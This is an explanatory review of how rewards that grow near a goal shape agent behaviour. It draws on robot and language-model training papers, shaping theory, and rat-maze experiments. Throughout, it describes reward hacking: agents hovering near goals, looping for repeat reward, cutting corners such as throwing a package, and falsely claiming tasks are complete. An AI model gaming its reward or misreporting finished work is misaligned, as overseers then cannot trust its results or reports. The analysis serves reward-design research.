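# Rewards that grow near a goal and the behavior they produce: evidence from animals, people and AI agents

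## What proximity-scaled rewards are and what they might distort

A proximity-scaled reward is given at each step and is larger the closer an agent is to its target. Engineers use such rewards in reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error from numerical feedback. In related work, psychologists study how animals and people change their behavior as a reward comes near. Rewarding an agent for being near the goal may teach it to stay near the goal, or to look finished, instead of finishing the job as its designers wanted.

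Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *RDA*, give a plain example. They trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a charger and plug it into a socket. GPT-5, an OpenAI model that reads text and images, wrote the reward. At every step the arm earned more the closer it held the charger to the socket and the better it lined the charger up, and full insertion carried a large bonus. The arm grasped the charger, reached the socket by about step 14, and stopped. It held the plug roughly a centimeter out of place until the 200-step attempt ran out, collecting the payment for closeness at every step and never the bonus. (This account is also GPT-5's, from video frames and the reward log.)

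### Basic terms

The arm is an *agent*, meaning anything that observes its situation and chooses actions. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose them. An *episode* is one attempt at the task, from start to termination, and the *reward* is the number the agent receives after each action. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over an episode, with later rewards usually counting for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the *discount factor* γ, which is at most 1. Lee and colleagues used γ = 0.95 for the arm, so a reward 14 steps away counted for about half as much as an immediate one.

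The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same vocabulary to language models. The situation is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the policy is the model itself. An episode, also called a rollout, is a complete response. Language models differ from robots in two ways that matter here. Nearly all language-model training sets γ to 1, so a reward loses no value when it is delayed. A robot's episode also normally ends at a goal, a failure or a step limit, whereas a language model ends its own episode by producing an end marker and can therefore stop too early, which the arm could not.

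### Nearness, progress and a fixed prize

People can easily confuse a reward for being near a goal with a reward for getting nearer, and both with a fixed prize that is worth more as it approaches. In an invented example that separates them, a plug starts 10 cm from a socket and moves 1 cm per step. Closeness is the share of the distance covered, insertion ends the episode, and the discount factor γ is 1 for now.

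| | Proximity-scaled reward | Progress reward | Fixed final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step from 2 cm to 1 cm | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Hold still at 1 cm | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Step back from 1 cm to 2 cm | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Total for going straight in | 5.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Total for stopping at 1 cm and waiting 50 steps | 49.5 | 0.9 | 0 |

Only the proximity-scaled column makes waiting profitable. Rewards of this kind are common in robotics. *A General Peg-in-Hole Assembly Policy Based on Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses 1 − tanh(*d*) at each step, where *d* combines the errors in position and angle. The formula gives 1 for a perfect fit and falls toward 0 as the error grows. (A separate bonus rewards alignment and insertion.)

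A progress reward is based on the change in closeness to the goal since the last step. *Fiatlux* (Bushuyeu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which a simulated humanoid replaces a light bulb, defines a potential Φ that scores each state from 0 at the starting distance to 1 at the target. The reward at each step is the current Φ minus the previous Φ. Over an episode the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the final Φ minus the initial Φ, so a robot that approaches and then retreats loses the reward it gained. If the rule instead rewarded only each new best distance, a robot could carry the old bulb almost to the disposal crate, drop it there, and keep nearly full credit.

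Discounting blurs the line between progress and nearness. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, show that when γ is below 1, the discounted sum of raw progress rewards over an endless episode equals

−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ) × [Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …].

The first term is fixed before the agent acts. The rest is a reward for closeness at every step, multiplied by 1 − γ, which is 0.05 when γ = 0.95. Potential-based shaping removes this reward for closeness by giving γΦ(next state) minus Φ(current state) at each step. In the table's example, the last centimeter still earns 0.1 under a progress reward and waiting earns nothing, so the equation alone does not show that an agent gains by stalling. Stalling becomes a problem when finishing is risky, because a failed attempt can lose progress, and the reward for recovering it comes later and is discounted.

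A fixed final reward is given only at the goal, and its size doesn't depend on how the agent got there. Its expected value still rises as the agent gets closer. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.60 ten steps away, 0.77 five steps away and 0.95 one step away. Without discounting, the expected values would be the same if each remaining step had a 5% chance of ruining the attempt. But an agent that waits one step from the goal receives no reward for being there.

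Most research on the *goal gradient*, the rise in effort near a reward that psychologists associate with Clark Hull, uses fixed rewards. A rat finds the same food at the end of a runway, and a customer with a full stamp card gets the same free coffee, regardless of what they did on the way. These studies can show that closeness alone changes effort, but not how behavior changes when closeness itself is rewarded, so they bear on proximity-scaled rewards only by analogy. The analogy may even be misleading, since a fixed reward gives a reason to hurry at the end, while rewarding closeness can give a reason to linger near the goal.

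### The behaviors in question

*Hovering* is staying near the target to collect reward instead of finishing. An observer would see the distance fall and then level off, with the success condition still unmet when time runs out. The arm at the socket fits that description, but there are two possible causes. Waiting may have earned more reward than inserting the plug, or inserting it would have earned more but the arm never learned the last movement in training. GPT-5 leaned toward the second explanation: the reward for closeness had nearly leveled off by the socket, which left little incentive to push. The next version of the reward added a term that rose steeply over the final centimeter, among other changes, and the search eventually solved the task. Since this fix increased the reward for closeness and improved its shape, it seems unlikely that rewarding closeness was itself the problem.

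Older work shows that an agent can stall even when it gets no reward for waiting. *Keeping Your Distance* (Trott, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) put an agent on a warped circular track and rewarded it only for how close it was to the goal after five steps. The agent got stuck at a local optimum, where any small move lowers the reward, because it had to move away from the goal before it could reach it. *Leveraging Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning on Robotics Problems with Sparse Rewards* (Vecerik, Hester and colleagues, 2017) reports the same problem with a plug and socket. Under a simple distance reward, the plug came to rest against the outside of the socket, and the agent never explored around the opening. To tell whether an agent stalls because waiting is rewarded or because it got stuck, one can compare the total reward for stalling with the total for finishing. If finishing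 yields more, the agent failed to learn the behavior with the higher reward.

*Looping* is repeating a cycle of actions that earns reward on every pass without making progress on the task. The standard example, which Yang and colleagues retell, is a boat-racing game whose agent circled a small area, repeatedly collecting the same items, and never completed the race. A path that keeps returning to the same states while the total reward rises is evidence of looping. Some cases fall between looping and hovering. For example, *Dejavu* (2025) warns that a robot rewarded for how closely its camera view matches a target view can find a similar pose and start "vibrating in place".

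*Corner-cutting* means passing the success check while skipping or breaking part of what the designers asked for. To detect it, an observer needs a second check on how the agent did the job, preferably written beforehand, because otherwise it may be hard to tell corner-cutting from a legitimate shortcut. Lee and colleagues asked a simulated humanoid to push a package to a target with both hands. Under one automatically written reward, it threw the package. In early rounds of their own system, it leaned on the box with its torso, which earned full task success but only 0.30 out of 1 for following the instruction. Bushuyeu and colleagues include the second check in their scoring. A robot that crushes a bulb while seating it scores both a success and a breakage, and their main measure counts only clean successes.

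A *false completion claim* is an agent's report that a task is done when it is not. Establishing one requires both the report and an independent check of the task's actual state. The hovering arm reported nothing, so it made no false claim. Even a clear mismatch may be an honest error of perception. Tan and colleagues had several models judge 180 real robot attempts, a third of them only partly successful. GPT-5 classified 83.9% correctly, and the general-purpose models often mistook near-misses for successes. The error can also enter through the reward. In training, Tan and colleagues counted a task as complete once estimated progress reached 0.95, so a robot could earn the final reward for a task it had not quite finished. In the plug-insertion test in *Event2Reward* (2026), a human operator decides whether the task is complete by checking that the plug is fully seated.

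*End-of-episode exploitation* is behavior that earns reward only because nothing after the final step counts. For example, a robot might fling a bulb at the crate in its last moment, gaining reward for closeness before the bulb breaks after the episode ends. Hurrying before a deadline doesn't qualify by itself, since a person with one minute left would sensibly hurry too. The signs of exploitation are that the behavior shifts when the experimenter changes the time limit and that it would lose reward if the episode continued. Designers can prevent some versions of this. In *Fiatlux*, the ladder must stay in position for a full second before the placement counts, and a climb succeeds only if the robot is moving slower than 1.5 meters per second at the top.

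### Why designers pay for nearness anyway

The obvious alternative is a *sparse* reward, typically 1 for success and 0 for everything else. It is simple to specify and never rewards waiting short of the goal. But a weak learner almost never succeeds, so it almost never gets a reward to learn from. On 12 simulated tabletop tasks, Lee and colleagues measured an average success rate of 17% with sparse rewards and 74% with hand-written *dense* rewards, which give feedback throughout the episode and typically combine distance terms with a success bonus.

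Language-model agents run into the same problem. A common training method, GRPO, samples a group of attempts at one task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, all the scores are equal and the model learns nothing from the group, as *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) explains. *Tev* (2026) calculates that at a 5% success rate, all 16 attempts in a group fail with probability 0.95¹⁶, or 44%. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter model with this problem. When it trained on real software bugs, only about 5% of its attempts passed any test, its average reward stayed flat, and it gained no new ability to fix bugs.

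Partial credit can separate attempts that would otherwise score the same. In *SpeechGym* (2026), which trains voice agents, 16% of groups of attempts provided a learning signal when only the final outcome was rewarded. Rewarding each turn raised this to 99.6%, because two failed attempts could still differ in how many tool calls (requests to outside software) they got right. But when every attempt in a group fails, the model learns to make better tool calls, and whether that helps it solve tasks depends on how closely correct tool calls are linked to success.

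Partial credit also helps only if the model can earn some. *RLVP* (2026) examined 48 software-repair tasks and found that two-thirds had a single failing test, so the share of tests passed was the same as overall success. On the remaining third, all 156 attempts by a 30-billion-parameter model scored zero. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) reports that methods designed for models that earn no reward, including dense rewards, failed on a simple graph-search task. Mixing in easier examples worked without any change to the training algorithm. Vecerik and colleagues overcame the problem by using human demonstrations.

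Shaped rewards also have less of an advantage when the agent starts out more capable. Tan and colleagues' simulated robots, which began from pretrained models, reached 79.9% success with sparse rewards and 81.0% with shaped ones, though the sparse version needed more attempts (560 against 395). Rewarding proximity is most justified when an agent rarely finishes the task but can already do some of the steps.

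### What each kind of evidence can establish

We can prove mathematically which policy is best under a given reward, discount factor and rule for ending the episode, but a real learner may not find that policy. The arm at the socket may be an example of a learner that didn't.

Experiments that vary the distance to a reward and measure speed, effort or honesty provide good evidence that closeness can change how animals and people behave. When the reward is fixed, however, these experiments provide no evidence about the effects of rewards that accumulate near the goal.

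Training experiments come closest to answering the question, because researchers can train the same agent on the same task, change only the reward, and trace a difference in behavior to that change. Tan and colleagues made this comparison on three real-robot tasks. Removing potential-based shaping cut success from 85.0% to 41.3%, and the robots settled in "good-enough" states short of completion. The result is strong evidence against the unshaped reward they used, but it covers only three tasks and one training setup. On its own, a stall like this could mean either that stopping earned the most reward or that finishing was too hard to learn.

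Observations of language-model agents at work can show that agents take shortcuts and falsely claim to have finished tasks, and how often. But these observations are much weaker evidence of the causes. Outsiders seldom know which rewards a developer used, and a model rewarded only for passing a final check could also learn to claim success falsely if the checker was easy to fool.

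## Theory: when paying for nearness changes the best behavior

In a simple example, an agent starts in cell 0 of a corridor whose cells are numbered 0 to 10. At each step it moves one cell forward, moves one cell back or stays where it is. Entering cell 10 ends the episode and gives a final reward, R = 10. Every other step gives a reward of x/10, where x is the cell in which the step ends, so a step that ends in cell 9 gives 0.9. The discount factor γ is 0.95. The policy with the highest total discounted reward is to walk to cell 9 and stay there forever, although the designer of this reward would presumably want the agent to walk straight to cell 10.

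Staying in cell 9 gives a reward of 0.9 now and at every later step. Discounted by a factor of 0.95 per step, these rewards add up to 0.9/(1 − 0.95) = 18. Entering cell 10 gives a reward of 10 and no further reward. Measured from cell 0, walking straight to cell 10 is worth 9.7, while stopping in cell 9 is worth 14.8. More training wouldn't stop this kind of hovering, because even a perfect learner would choose to stay in cell 9.

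### The condition for delay

Suppose the agent puts off finishing by one step. It collects the nearness reward for that step, call it c, and gets the prize one step later, when the prize is worth γR. Delay pays if c + γR > R, which rearranges to

c > (1 − γ)R.

The right-hand side is the value the agent loses by receiving the prize one step late, here 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. In cell 9 the agent receives 0.9 for waiting that step, so waiting is better. It faces the same choice at the next step, so if waiting once is worthwhile, waiting again is too. The best policy is therefore either to finish at once or never to finish. Waiting n steps and then finishing is worth 18 − 8 × 0.95ⁿ, which is 10 for n = 0, 13.2 for n = 10, and approaches 18 as n grows.

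A designer can reverse the inequality by changing any of its three terms, for example by making the prize bigger. The agent finishes if R exceeds c/(1 − γ). This threshold is 18 in the corridor, but it rises quickly as γ approaches 1, reaching 90 at γ = 0.99. With a nearness reward of up to 1 per step, as in the peg-in-hole formula described earlier, the final bonus needs to be above 20 at γ = 0.95 and above 100 at γ = 0.99 to ensure that finishing is the better choice.

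Lowering γ also works. With R = 10, the corridor agent finishes whenever γ is below 0.91. Raising γ makes never reaching the goal more attractive, even though engineers often raise it to make an agent give more weight to a distant goal.

The third option is to lower c, most simply by subtracting 1 from every step's nearness reward. The differences between the cells' rewards stay the same, but a step in cell 9 now gives −0.1 instead of 0.9. Waiting there forever is worth −2, so the agent goes straight to the goal. The sign of a distance-based reward can therefore be enough to determine whether it causes hovering. Hlynsson and Wiskott (2021), in *Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping*, describe a reward of this kind, which equals minus the distance to the goal until the agent is close enough to count as having arrived.

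Negative rewards create the opposite incentive, to end the episode by any available route. Suppose cell 0 has a side door that ends the episode with no reward, and the prize is only 5. Walking to cell 10 incurs 3.9 in discounted penalties, and the prize is worth only 3.2 after discounting, so the best policy is to leave by the door.

Risk makes hovering more attractive when failure sets the agent back. With the positive reward, raising the prize to 20 is enough to make the agent finish when entry is certain. But if a failed attempt sends the agent back to cell 0, where starting over is worth about 14, trying to enter is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above about 66%, because staying in cell 9 is worth 18. If the prize were the only reward, any chance of success would make trying worthwhile. If a failed attempt leaves the agent in cell 9, the condition for hovering is still c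 > (1 − γ)R, whatever the odds.

### Time limits

Most training episodes have a time limit. If an episode ends after 50 steps and there is no discounting (γ = 1), the loss from delay, (1 − γ)R, is zero. Any positive nearness reward then makes delay worthwhile, however large the prize. Going straight in earns 14.5 (4.5 on the way and 10 at the end), while never going in earns 41.4. The best policy is to wait in cell 9 and enter on the last step, for a total of 50.5. The agent enters because the prize of 10 is more than the 0.9 it would earn by staying for that step. With γ = 0.95 and a time limit, it also waits and enters on the last step.

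An evaluator who recorded only the success rate would see 100% and miss the distortion, a delay in completion from step 10 to step 50.

Waiting does lower the success rate if the last move can fail. Suppose each attempt to enter succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise leaves the agent in cell 9 with its 0.9. Working backward from the end of the episode shows that the best policy is to start trying when two steps remain. Both attempts fail in 4% of episodes. An agent that started trying on arrival would have up to 41 attempts and would almost never fail.

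To enter on the last step, the agent must also be able to keep track of the step count. If its observations leave out the count and it has no memory, it must follow the same rule every time it stands in cell 9. Always staying earns 41.4, always entering earns 14.5, and entering at random with some fixed probability earns less than always staying. So under the same reward and limit, the best behavior changes from finishing late to never finishing when the agent can't track time. The result is similar if the episode can end at any step. If each step has a 5% chance of being the last, the expected total is the same as with γ = 0.95 and no limit, and the agent waits until the episode ends by chance.

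The behavior an agent learns also depends on how its learning algorithm handles the time limit. Many algorithms estimate the future reward available from each state, and their designers must decide what value to use when time runs out. If they set it to zero, the algorithm learns to solve the 50-step problem. If they treat the limit as an interruption and use an estimate of the reward that would have followed, the algorithm learns to solve the endless problem, which in the corridor with γ = 0.95 means learning to hover.

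### Paying for approach but not charging for retreat

Designers can try to prevent hovering by rewarding movement toward the goal instead of position. If a step away from the goal costs nothing, though, the agent can earn the same approach reward over and over. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on a 1999 paper of the same name, gives a small undiscounted example. Each step costs 1, the goal pays 100, and the designer adds 3 for every step in the right direction. One step forward and one step back then earn 2 − 1 = 1. The agent can repeat the pair indefinitely, so shuttling eventually earns more than the goal. (Klassen adds that a simulated bicycle rewarded in this way learned to ride in circles.)

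Suppose the corridor gives a bonus b for each forward step that ends short of the goal, instead of the nearness reward. From cell 9, stepping back and then forward delays the prize by two steps, which reduces its discounted value by (1 − γ²)R = 0.975. The forward step earns b one step from now, which is worth 0.95b. The loop is therefore worthwhile only if b is above about 1.03, so a bonus of 0.1 is harmless at this discount factor. Without discounting, the delay doesn't reduce the prize's value, so any positive bonus makes the loop worthwhile.

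An obvious fix is to give each bonus only once. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, a study of reward functions written by language models, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) note that one-time bonuses prevent repeated collection but can still change which path is best. For example, the corridor could have a marker in an alcove beside cell 9 that gives a single bonus when touched. The detour takes two steps, so it is worthwhile if the bonus exceeds 0.975. The agent then finishes two steps late, a much milder fault than never finishing. Wang and colleagues regard repeated per-step bonuses as the more serious problem because such bonuses can favor longer episodes.

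A more thorough fix is the progress reward, which subtracts as much for each retreat as it added for the approach. The total reward for any loop is then zero, apart from the effects of discounting.

### The invariance theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out exactly what the charge should be. Their setting is a *Markov decision process*: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each transition, and a discount factor. The designer picks any potential Φ and adds to every transition the shaping reward defined earlier,

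F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state).

The theorem is that a policy is optimal with the added reward if and only if it is optimal without it, however well or badly Φ measures progress.

The proof adds up F along an episode, discounting each step as usual:

- Step 1 contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀).
- Step 2 contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁).
- Step 3 contributes γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂).

The positive term in each line cancels the negative term in the next. After N steps, only two terms remain:

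γᴺΦ(last state) − Φ(s₀).

The starting potential Φ(s₀) is fixed before the agent acts, so it is the same for every policy. The other term must vanish for the theorem to hold. In an endless task with γ below 1 and a bounded potential, it shrinks to zero as N grows. In a task that ends, the designer must set the potential of the final state to zero. When γ = 1, the theorem also requires every policy to reach the end eventually, as stated in Klassen's slides. The undiscounted corridor meets this requirement only if it has a time limit.

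In the corridor, we replace the x/10 reward with shaping based on the potential Φ = x/10, with Φ = 0 in cell 10. Each step spent waiting in cell 9 then gives a reward of 0.95 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.045, so waiting forever has a value of −0.045/0.05 = −0.9. Entering cell 10 gives a shaping reward of 0.95 × 0 − 0.9 = −0.9, plus the prize. Shaping lowers the value of both choices by 0.9, so they differ only by the prize. The table gives the value of each action in cell 9, assuming the best possible choices afterward.

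| Action in cell 9 | Prize only | Prize and nearness reward | Prize and potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter cell 10 | 10 | 10 | 9.1 |
| Stay in cell 9 | 9.5 | 18 | 8.6 |
| Step back to cell 8 | 9.0 | 17.9 | 8.1 |

Potential-based shaping lowers every value by 0.9, the potential of cell 9, so the ranking doesn't change. The nearness reward reverses the ranking, making even stepping back and returning to cell 9 to hover worth more than finishing.

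The shaping still helps a learner that has not yet found the prize. In cell 8, the shaping reward is 0.055 for moving forward, −0.04 for staying and −0.135 for moving back. The agent gets feedback in the right direction at every step up to cell 9, and the shaping reward on the last step subtracts the potential it has built up. Shuttling between cells doesn't help the agent. For example, going from cell 9 to cell 8 and back gives a discounted shaping reward of about −0.09.

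The best choice of Φ would be the true value of each state, which in the corridor is 10 in cell 9, 9.5 in cell 8, and so on down to 6.3 in cell 0. Every correct step then has a total reward of zero, and every wrong step immediately has a negative total reward. Waiting in cell 9 gives a reward of −0.5, a loss equal to the (1 − γ)R in the condition for delay. A designer who knew these values would already have solved the task, so in practice Φ is an approximation.

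*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves a converse. As Hlynsson and Wiskott restate it, for any added reward that doesn't have the potential-based form, there are some transition probabilities and some task reward for which no policy that is optimal with the addition is optimal for the original task. The converse guarantees only that such a case exists, so a nearness reward without that form may still do no harm in a given task. For example, the corridor's x/10 payment doesn't have the form, but with a prize of 20 and certain entry, the agent still finishes on time.

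### Why the terminal potential must be zero

The potential of the final state can change which policy is best, and it's easy to overlook because the agent takes no action there. In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) gives an example in which an agent chooses between two end states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the first is worth 1000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1, the best policy is to go to the state with a reward of 0.

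Grześ had earlier proposed setting the final shaping *reward* to zero, and he explains why that fails. A designer could have placed the same lopsided potentials one step earlier, and the agent would have collected them before the correction applied. Setting the final *potential* to zero does work. The last shaping reward then becomes minus the potential of the state before, so it cancels whatever the agent has gained or lost along the way. (In undiscounted tasks, Grześ shows, any constant works as long as all end states share it.)

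In the basic corridor the mistake would be harmless. If cell 10 kept a potential of 1, the agent would receive an extra 0.95 for entering it, which would make the prize a little bigger. The mistake causes problems when an episode can end in more than one place. Grześ points out that a time limit automatically creates this situation, because the episode ends wherever the agent is when time runs out. A cell's potential must count as zero when the episode ends there, even if the cell keeps its usual potential in episodes that pass through it.

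Letting the final state keep its potential can also lead the agent to exploit the end of the episode. Suppose the agent is in cell 6 with one step left and no discounting. It can walk to cell 7 or leap to cell 9, from which it would fall back to cell 0 on the following step. If the final state keeps its potential, the reward is 0.1 for walking and 0.3 for leaping, so the agent leaps. With two steps left it would walk, because the fall would happen before the episode ended. If the terminal potential is zero, both moves on the last step give −0.6, so the agent has no reason to leap. The original nearness reward has the same flaw as the kept potential, since it gives 0.9 for ending in cell 9 and only 0.7 for ending in cell 7.

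### Keeping the terminal potential pays for stopping early

Some designers deliberately keep a nonzero terminal potential, as in the method *Tev* uses to train language-model agents on long computing tasks. The method uses no discounting and starts every attempt at Φ = 0, so if the terminal potential were zero, the shaping rewards would add up to zero over every attempt. A group of failed attempts would then all get the same total, leaving GRPO with nothing to learn from. Setting the terminal potential to zero keeps shaping from changing the best behavior, but it also removes the partial credit that this kind of training needs.

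The method therefore gives a reward of 1 + λ to an attempt that passes the final check and λΦ to one that doesn't, where Φ is the fraction of the work completed and λ sets the weight of partial credit. *Tev* uses λ = 0.25, so a passing attempt gets 1.25 and a failing attempt gets at most 0.25. The agent can still gain by settling for partial credit, because it has to choose before it knows whether the next step will work.

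Put the corridor agent in cell 9 with Φ = 0.9, no discounting, and an action that stops the episode. The last step passes the check with probability p, and if it fails it wrecks the work, leaving Φ = 0. Trying is worth p(1 + λ), and stopping is worth λΦ. So trying pays only if

p > λΦ/(1 + λ).

The threshold is 0.225/1.25, or 18%, for λ = 0.25 and 0.9/2, or 45%, for λ = 1. If only the final check counted, any chance above zero would justify trying. An agent trained to optimality under the kept potential would therefore give up on some tasks it could sometimes finish.

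The threshold depends heavily on how far a failed attempt lowers the potential. If failure leaves the potential at Φ′ instead of zero, the condition becomes p > λ(Φ − Φ′)/(1 + λ − λΦ′).

| What failure does, starting from Φ = 0.9 | Chance of success needed, λ = 0.25 | Chance of success needed, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrecks all the work (Φ′ = 0) | 18% | 45% |
| Damages part of it (Φ′ = 0.6) | 7% | 21% |
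| Changes nothing (Φ′ = 0.9) | Any | Any |

An agent that can save a copy of its work before a risky step is in the last row, so the kept potential gives it no reason to stop. The problem is therefore probably less severe in software tasks, where files are easy to copy, than for a robot holding a light bulb.

*Tev* gives a general bound on this distortion. A policy with a lower pass rate can earn more reward only if the two pass rates differ by less than λ/(1 + λ) and its failures end closer to completion. The bound is 0.2 for λ = 0.25, which is consistent with the 18% threshold, and 0.5 for λ = 1. A small λ therefore limits how many successes the agent can give up and still earn more reward, but it also makes the nearness signal weaker relative to the final check.

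This reward also does not encourage or discourage false claims of completion. An attempt that submits unfinished work earns λΦ, and so does an attempt that runs out of its budget with the files in the same state. A designer who wants to discourage such claims has to add a penalty for them.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem compares policies by their total reward, and it covers more than the single best one. Klassen notes that shaping shifts the value of every policy in a given state by the same amount, so a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal. But the theorem doesn't describe how a learner reaches such a policy or how long that takes.

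In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) compared two learners that used Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps an estimate, called a Q-value, of the future reward from each action in each state. One learner received potential-based shaping rewards, while the other received none but started with Q-values that were higher by Φ(s) in every state s. Wiewiora proved that, given the same experiences, both learners change their Q-values by the same amounts. They also choose actions with the same probabilities under the usual selection rules, which depend only on the differences between a state's Q-values.

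Potential-based shaping therefore amounts to a first guess about which states are good. Experience can correct a bad guess, but slowly. Suppose a designer mistakenly gives cell 3 a very high potential, and the learner moves each estimate a tenth of the way toward its latest evidence. As long as staying in cell 3 looks best, the inflated estimate falls by only 0.5% per visit and takes about 140 visits to halve. During this period the agent would hover there, even though the reward provably doesn't favor hovering. Wiewiora warns that the choice of potential can matter far more in larger problems, where initial estimates that are too low can make the time needed to find the goal grow exponentially with the number of states and actions.

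The original proof also assumes that each state's potential stays fixed, which rules out a progress score learned during training. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) showed that the potential may change over time if the designer subtracts the score a state had when the agent arrived in it, so that the terms still cancel. Suppose the score of cell 9 falls from 0.9 to 0.7 while the agent is there. The agent has already received credit based on 0.9, so the next step must subtract 0.9. A program that uses the latest version to recompute both scores subtracts only 0.7 and lets the agent keep the difference, which rewards it for visiting states whose scores are about to fall.

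Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) recount in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* that one extension, a 2015 method for converting arbitrary rewards into potential-based form, was believed to preserve optimal policies until a 2022 proof showed that it did so only for the first action of an episode. A reward that resembles the potential-based formula can therefore still change which behavior is best.

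Language models have renewed interest in the guarantee because they can score progress easily but make mistakes. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) proves that using a language model's scores as a potential leaves the optimal policies unchanged, however wrong the scores are. The proof assumes an endless task with γ below 1. The paper checks the result on a three-state example with γ = 0.9, where the best policy earns 0.9 and finishes in two steps. With Φ = 1 in every state, the shaped value was 0.71, which equals 0.9 − 1 + 0.9². The last term comes from the final state's potential, which should have been zero. The error did no harm here because the example has only one place to finish, but it could in a task where the agent can stop early. Most language-model agents have such tasks and usually train without discounting, so for them the guarantee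 depends entirely on handling the final state correctly.

The guarantee also doesn't hold if the algorithm maximizes something other than total reward. Misra, Langford and Artzi (2017), in *Mapping Instructions and Visual Observations to Actions with Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to move blocks according to written instructions. They used potential-based terms but trained on the immediate reward for each action to reduce the data needed, and they acknowledge that the theorem doesn't apply to this. The agent often got close to the goal and then failed to stop. Demonstrations took 15.2 steps on average, while the agent took 28.7 and reached the 40-step limit in 55% of attempts. Misra and colleagues attribute this to the agent rarely reaching the goal in training, so it had little chance to learn what to do there. Their reward may have contributed, since the penalty was 1 for stopping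 in the wrong place and much less for an ordinary extra step, which gave the agent good reason to keep moving when it was unsure whether it had arrived.

Finally, the theorem applies to whatever final reward the designer wrote, including a mistaken one. Suppose a false door is painted beside cell 5, and the program checking for success can't tell it from the entrance to cell 10. Reaching the false door takes six steps and is worth 7.7 at the start, while reaching the real goal takes ten and is worth 6.3, so the best policy is to take the false door. Potential-based shaping with a terminal potential of zero lowers both values by the same amount, so the false door remains the best choice.

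## Experiments on animals approaching a reward

Most of the early evidence on behavior near a goal comes from rats in mazes. The rat starts at one end, food is at the other, and at each junction the rat can take the path toward the food or a blind alley. Over repeated runs, it stops entering the blind alleys. The reward is fixed, but as the rat gets closer to the food, the delay before eating shrinks and the expected value of going on rises.

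### Hull's hypothesis and the order of learning

Clark Hull proposed the goal gradient hypothesis in 1932. In his account, eating strengthens the links between what a rat sensed on the way to food and what it did next. It strengthens the link to the last act before the food the most, and links to earlier acts less.

Hull (1934), in *The Concept of the Habit-Family Hierarchy and Maze Learning*, works with assumed values for this effect. One run strengthens the tendency to take a path 10 units long by 4.28, and the tendency to take a path 38 units long by 0.96. The paper also gives 1.81 for 27 units and 0.77 for 41. All four values fit the formula

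strength added = 10 − 2.49 × ln(distance).

Halving the distance therefore always adds about 1.7, whether from 40 units to 20 or from 2 to 1, and the curve is steepest next to the food. A rat that took the short path on only two runs out of ten would still come to prefer it, because 2 × 4.28 = 8.56 is more than 8 × 0.96 = 7.68.

Rats should therefore stop entering the blind alleys nearest the food first. They should also stop entering long blind alleys before short ones, because a long detour delays the food more. Maier and Schneirla (1964), in *Principles of Animal Psychology*, a textbook first published in 1935, compared these predictions with the maze studies of the time.

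The prediction about position was roughly right. Maier and Schneirla regrouped Warden's 1923 records of 35 rats in a maze with nine blind alleys. The rats needed an average of 13.6 trials to stop entering the three alleys nearest the food, 32.5 for the middle three and 29.9 for the first three. The end of the maze was clearly easier, but difficulty did not change steadily across the rest of it. Every day, Borovski (1927) changed the half of the route near the start for some rats and the half near the food for others. Rats made many more errors when the half near the food kept changing, as one would expect if they learn a maze backward from the food.

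The prediction about length did worse. Maier and Schneirla say that rats don't drop long blind alleys sooner than short ones. They also object that rats often go partway into an alley and turn back before they give it up altogether. If rats chose by comparing strengths at the junction, they should decide there whether to enter.

In his 1934 paper, Hull proposed that when an alley points toward the food, the rat has a strong tendency to run straight on through its closed end. Each time the wall stops the rat, this tendency weakens, first at the wall and then farther back, so the rat turns around a little earlier on each visit until it no longer enters. Rats should therefore take longer to stop entering long alleys of this kind than short ones, the reverse of the prediction for alleys that point away from the food. This explains the partial entries, but it also makes the hypothesis harder to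 test, because experimenters must sort the alleys by direction before they can use length as evidence for or against it.

### Running speed

If being closer to food strengthens a rat's tendency to act, the rat might also run faster as it approaches. Hull timed rats along a straight runway in 1934 and found that they generally sped up as they neared the food. *Approach-Avoidance Conflict* (1970) describes a later test in which 16 rats ran 20 feet for sugar water. Their speed also changed with distance, and the relationship had both a linear and a curved component. In both experiments, only the distance varied, and the expected value changed with it.

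In *Speed of Locomotion Gradient and Its Relation to the Goal Gradient* (1939), G. C. Drew showed with 207 rats that whether rats speed up as they near food depends on how the experimenter schedules the runs. Under Hull's conditions, Drew's rats sped up toward the food, as Hull's had. When Drew spaced the trials out, they ran at a constant speed along the runway, although the food and the distance were the same.

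This result weakens the use of speed as evidence for Hull's account of learning more than it weakens the account itself. A rested rat might run at full speed from the start and still have learned the last part of the route best. If so, researchers can't confirm the hypothesis by finding a speed gradient or refute it by finding constant speed. Drew's finding also rules out the simple version of the goal gradient that people often take from Hull, in which being closer to a fixed reward is enough to raise effort. Loyalty-card studies, which borrow Hull's idea, therefore need their own evidence that the effect occurs in customers.

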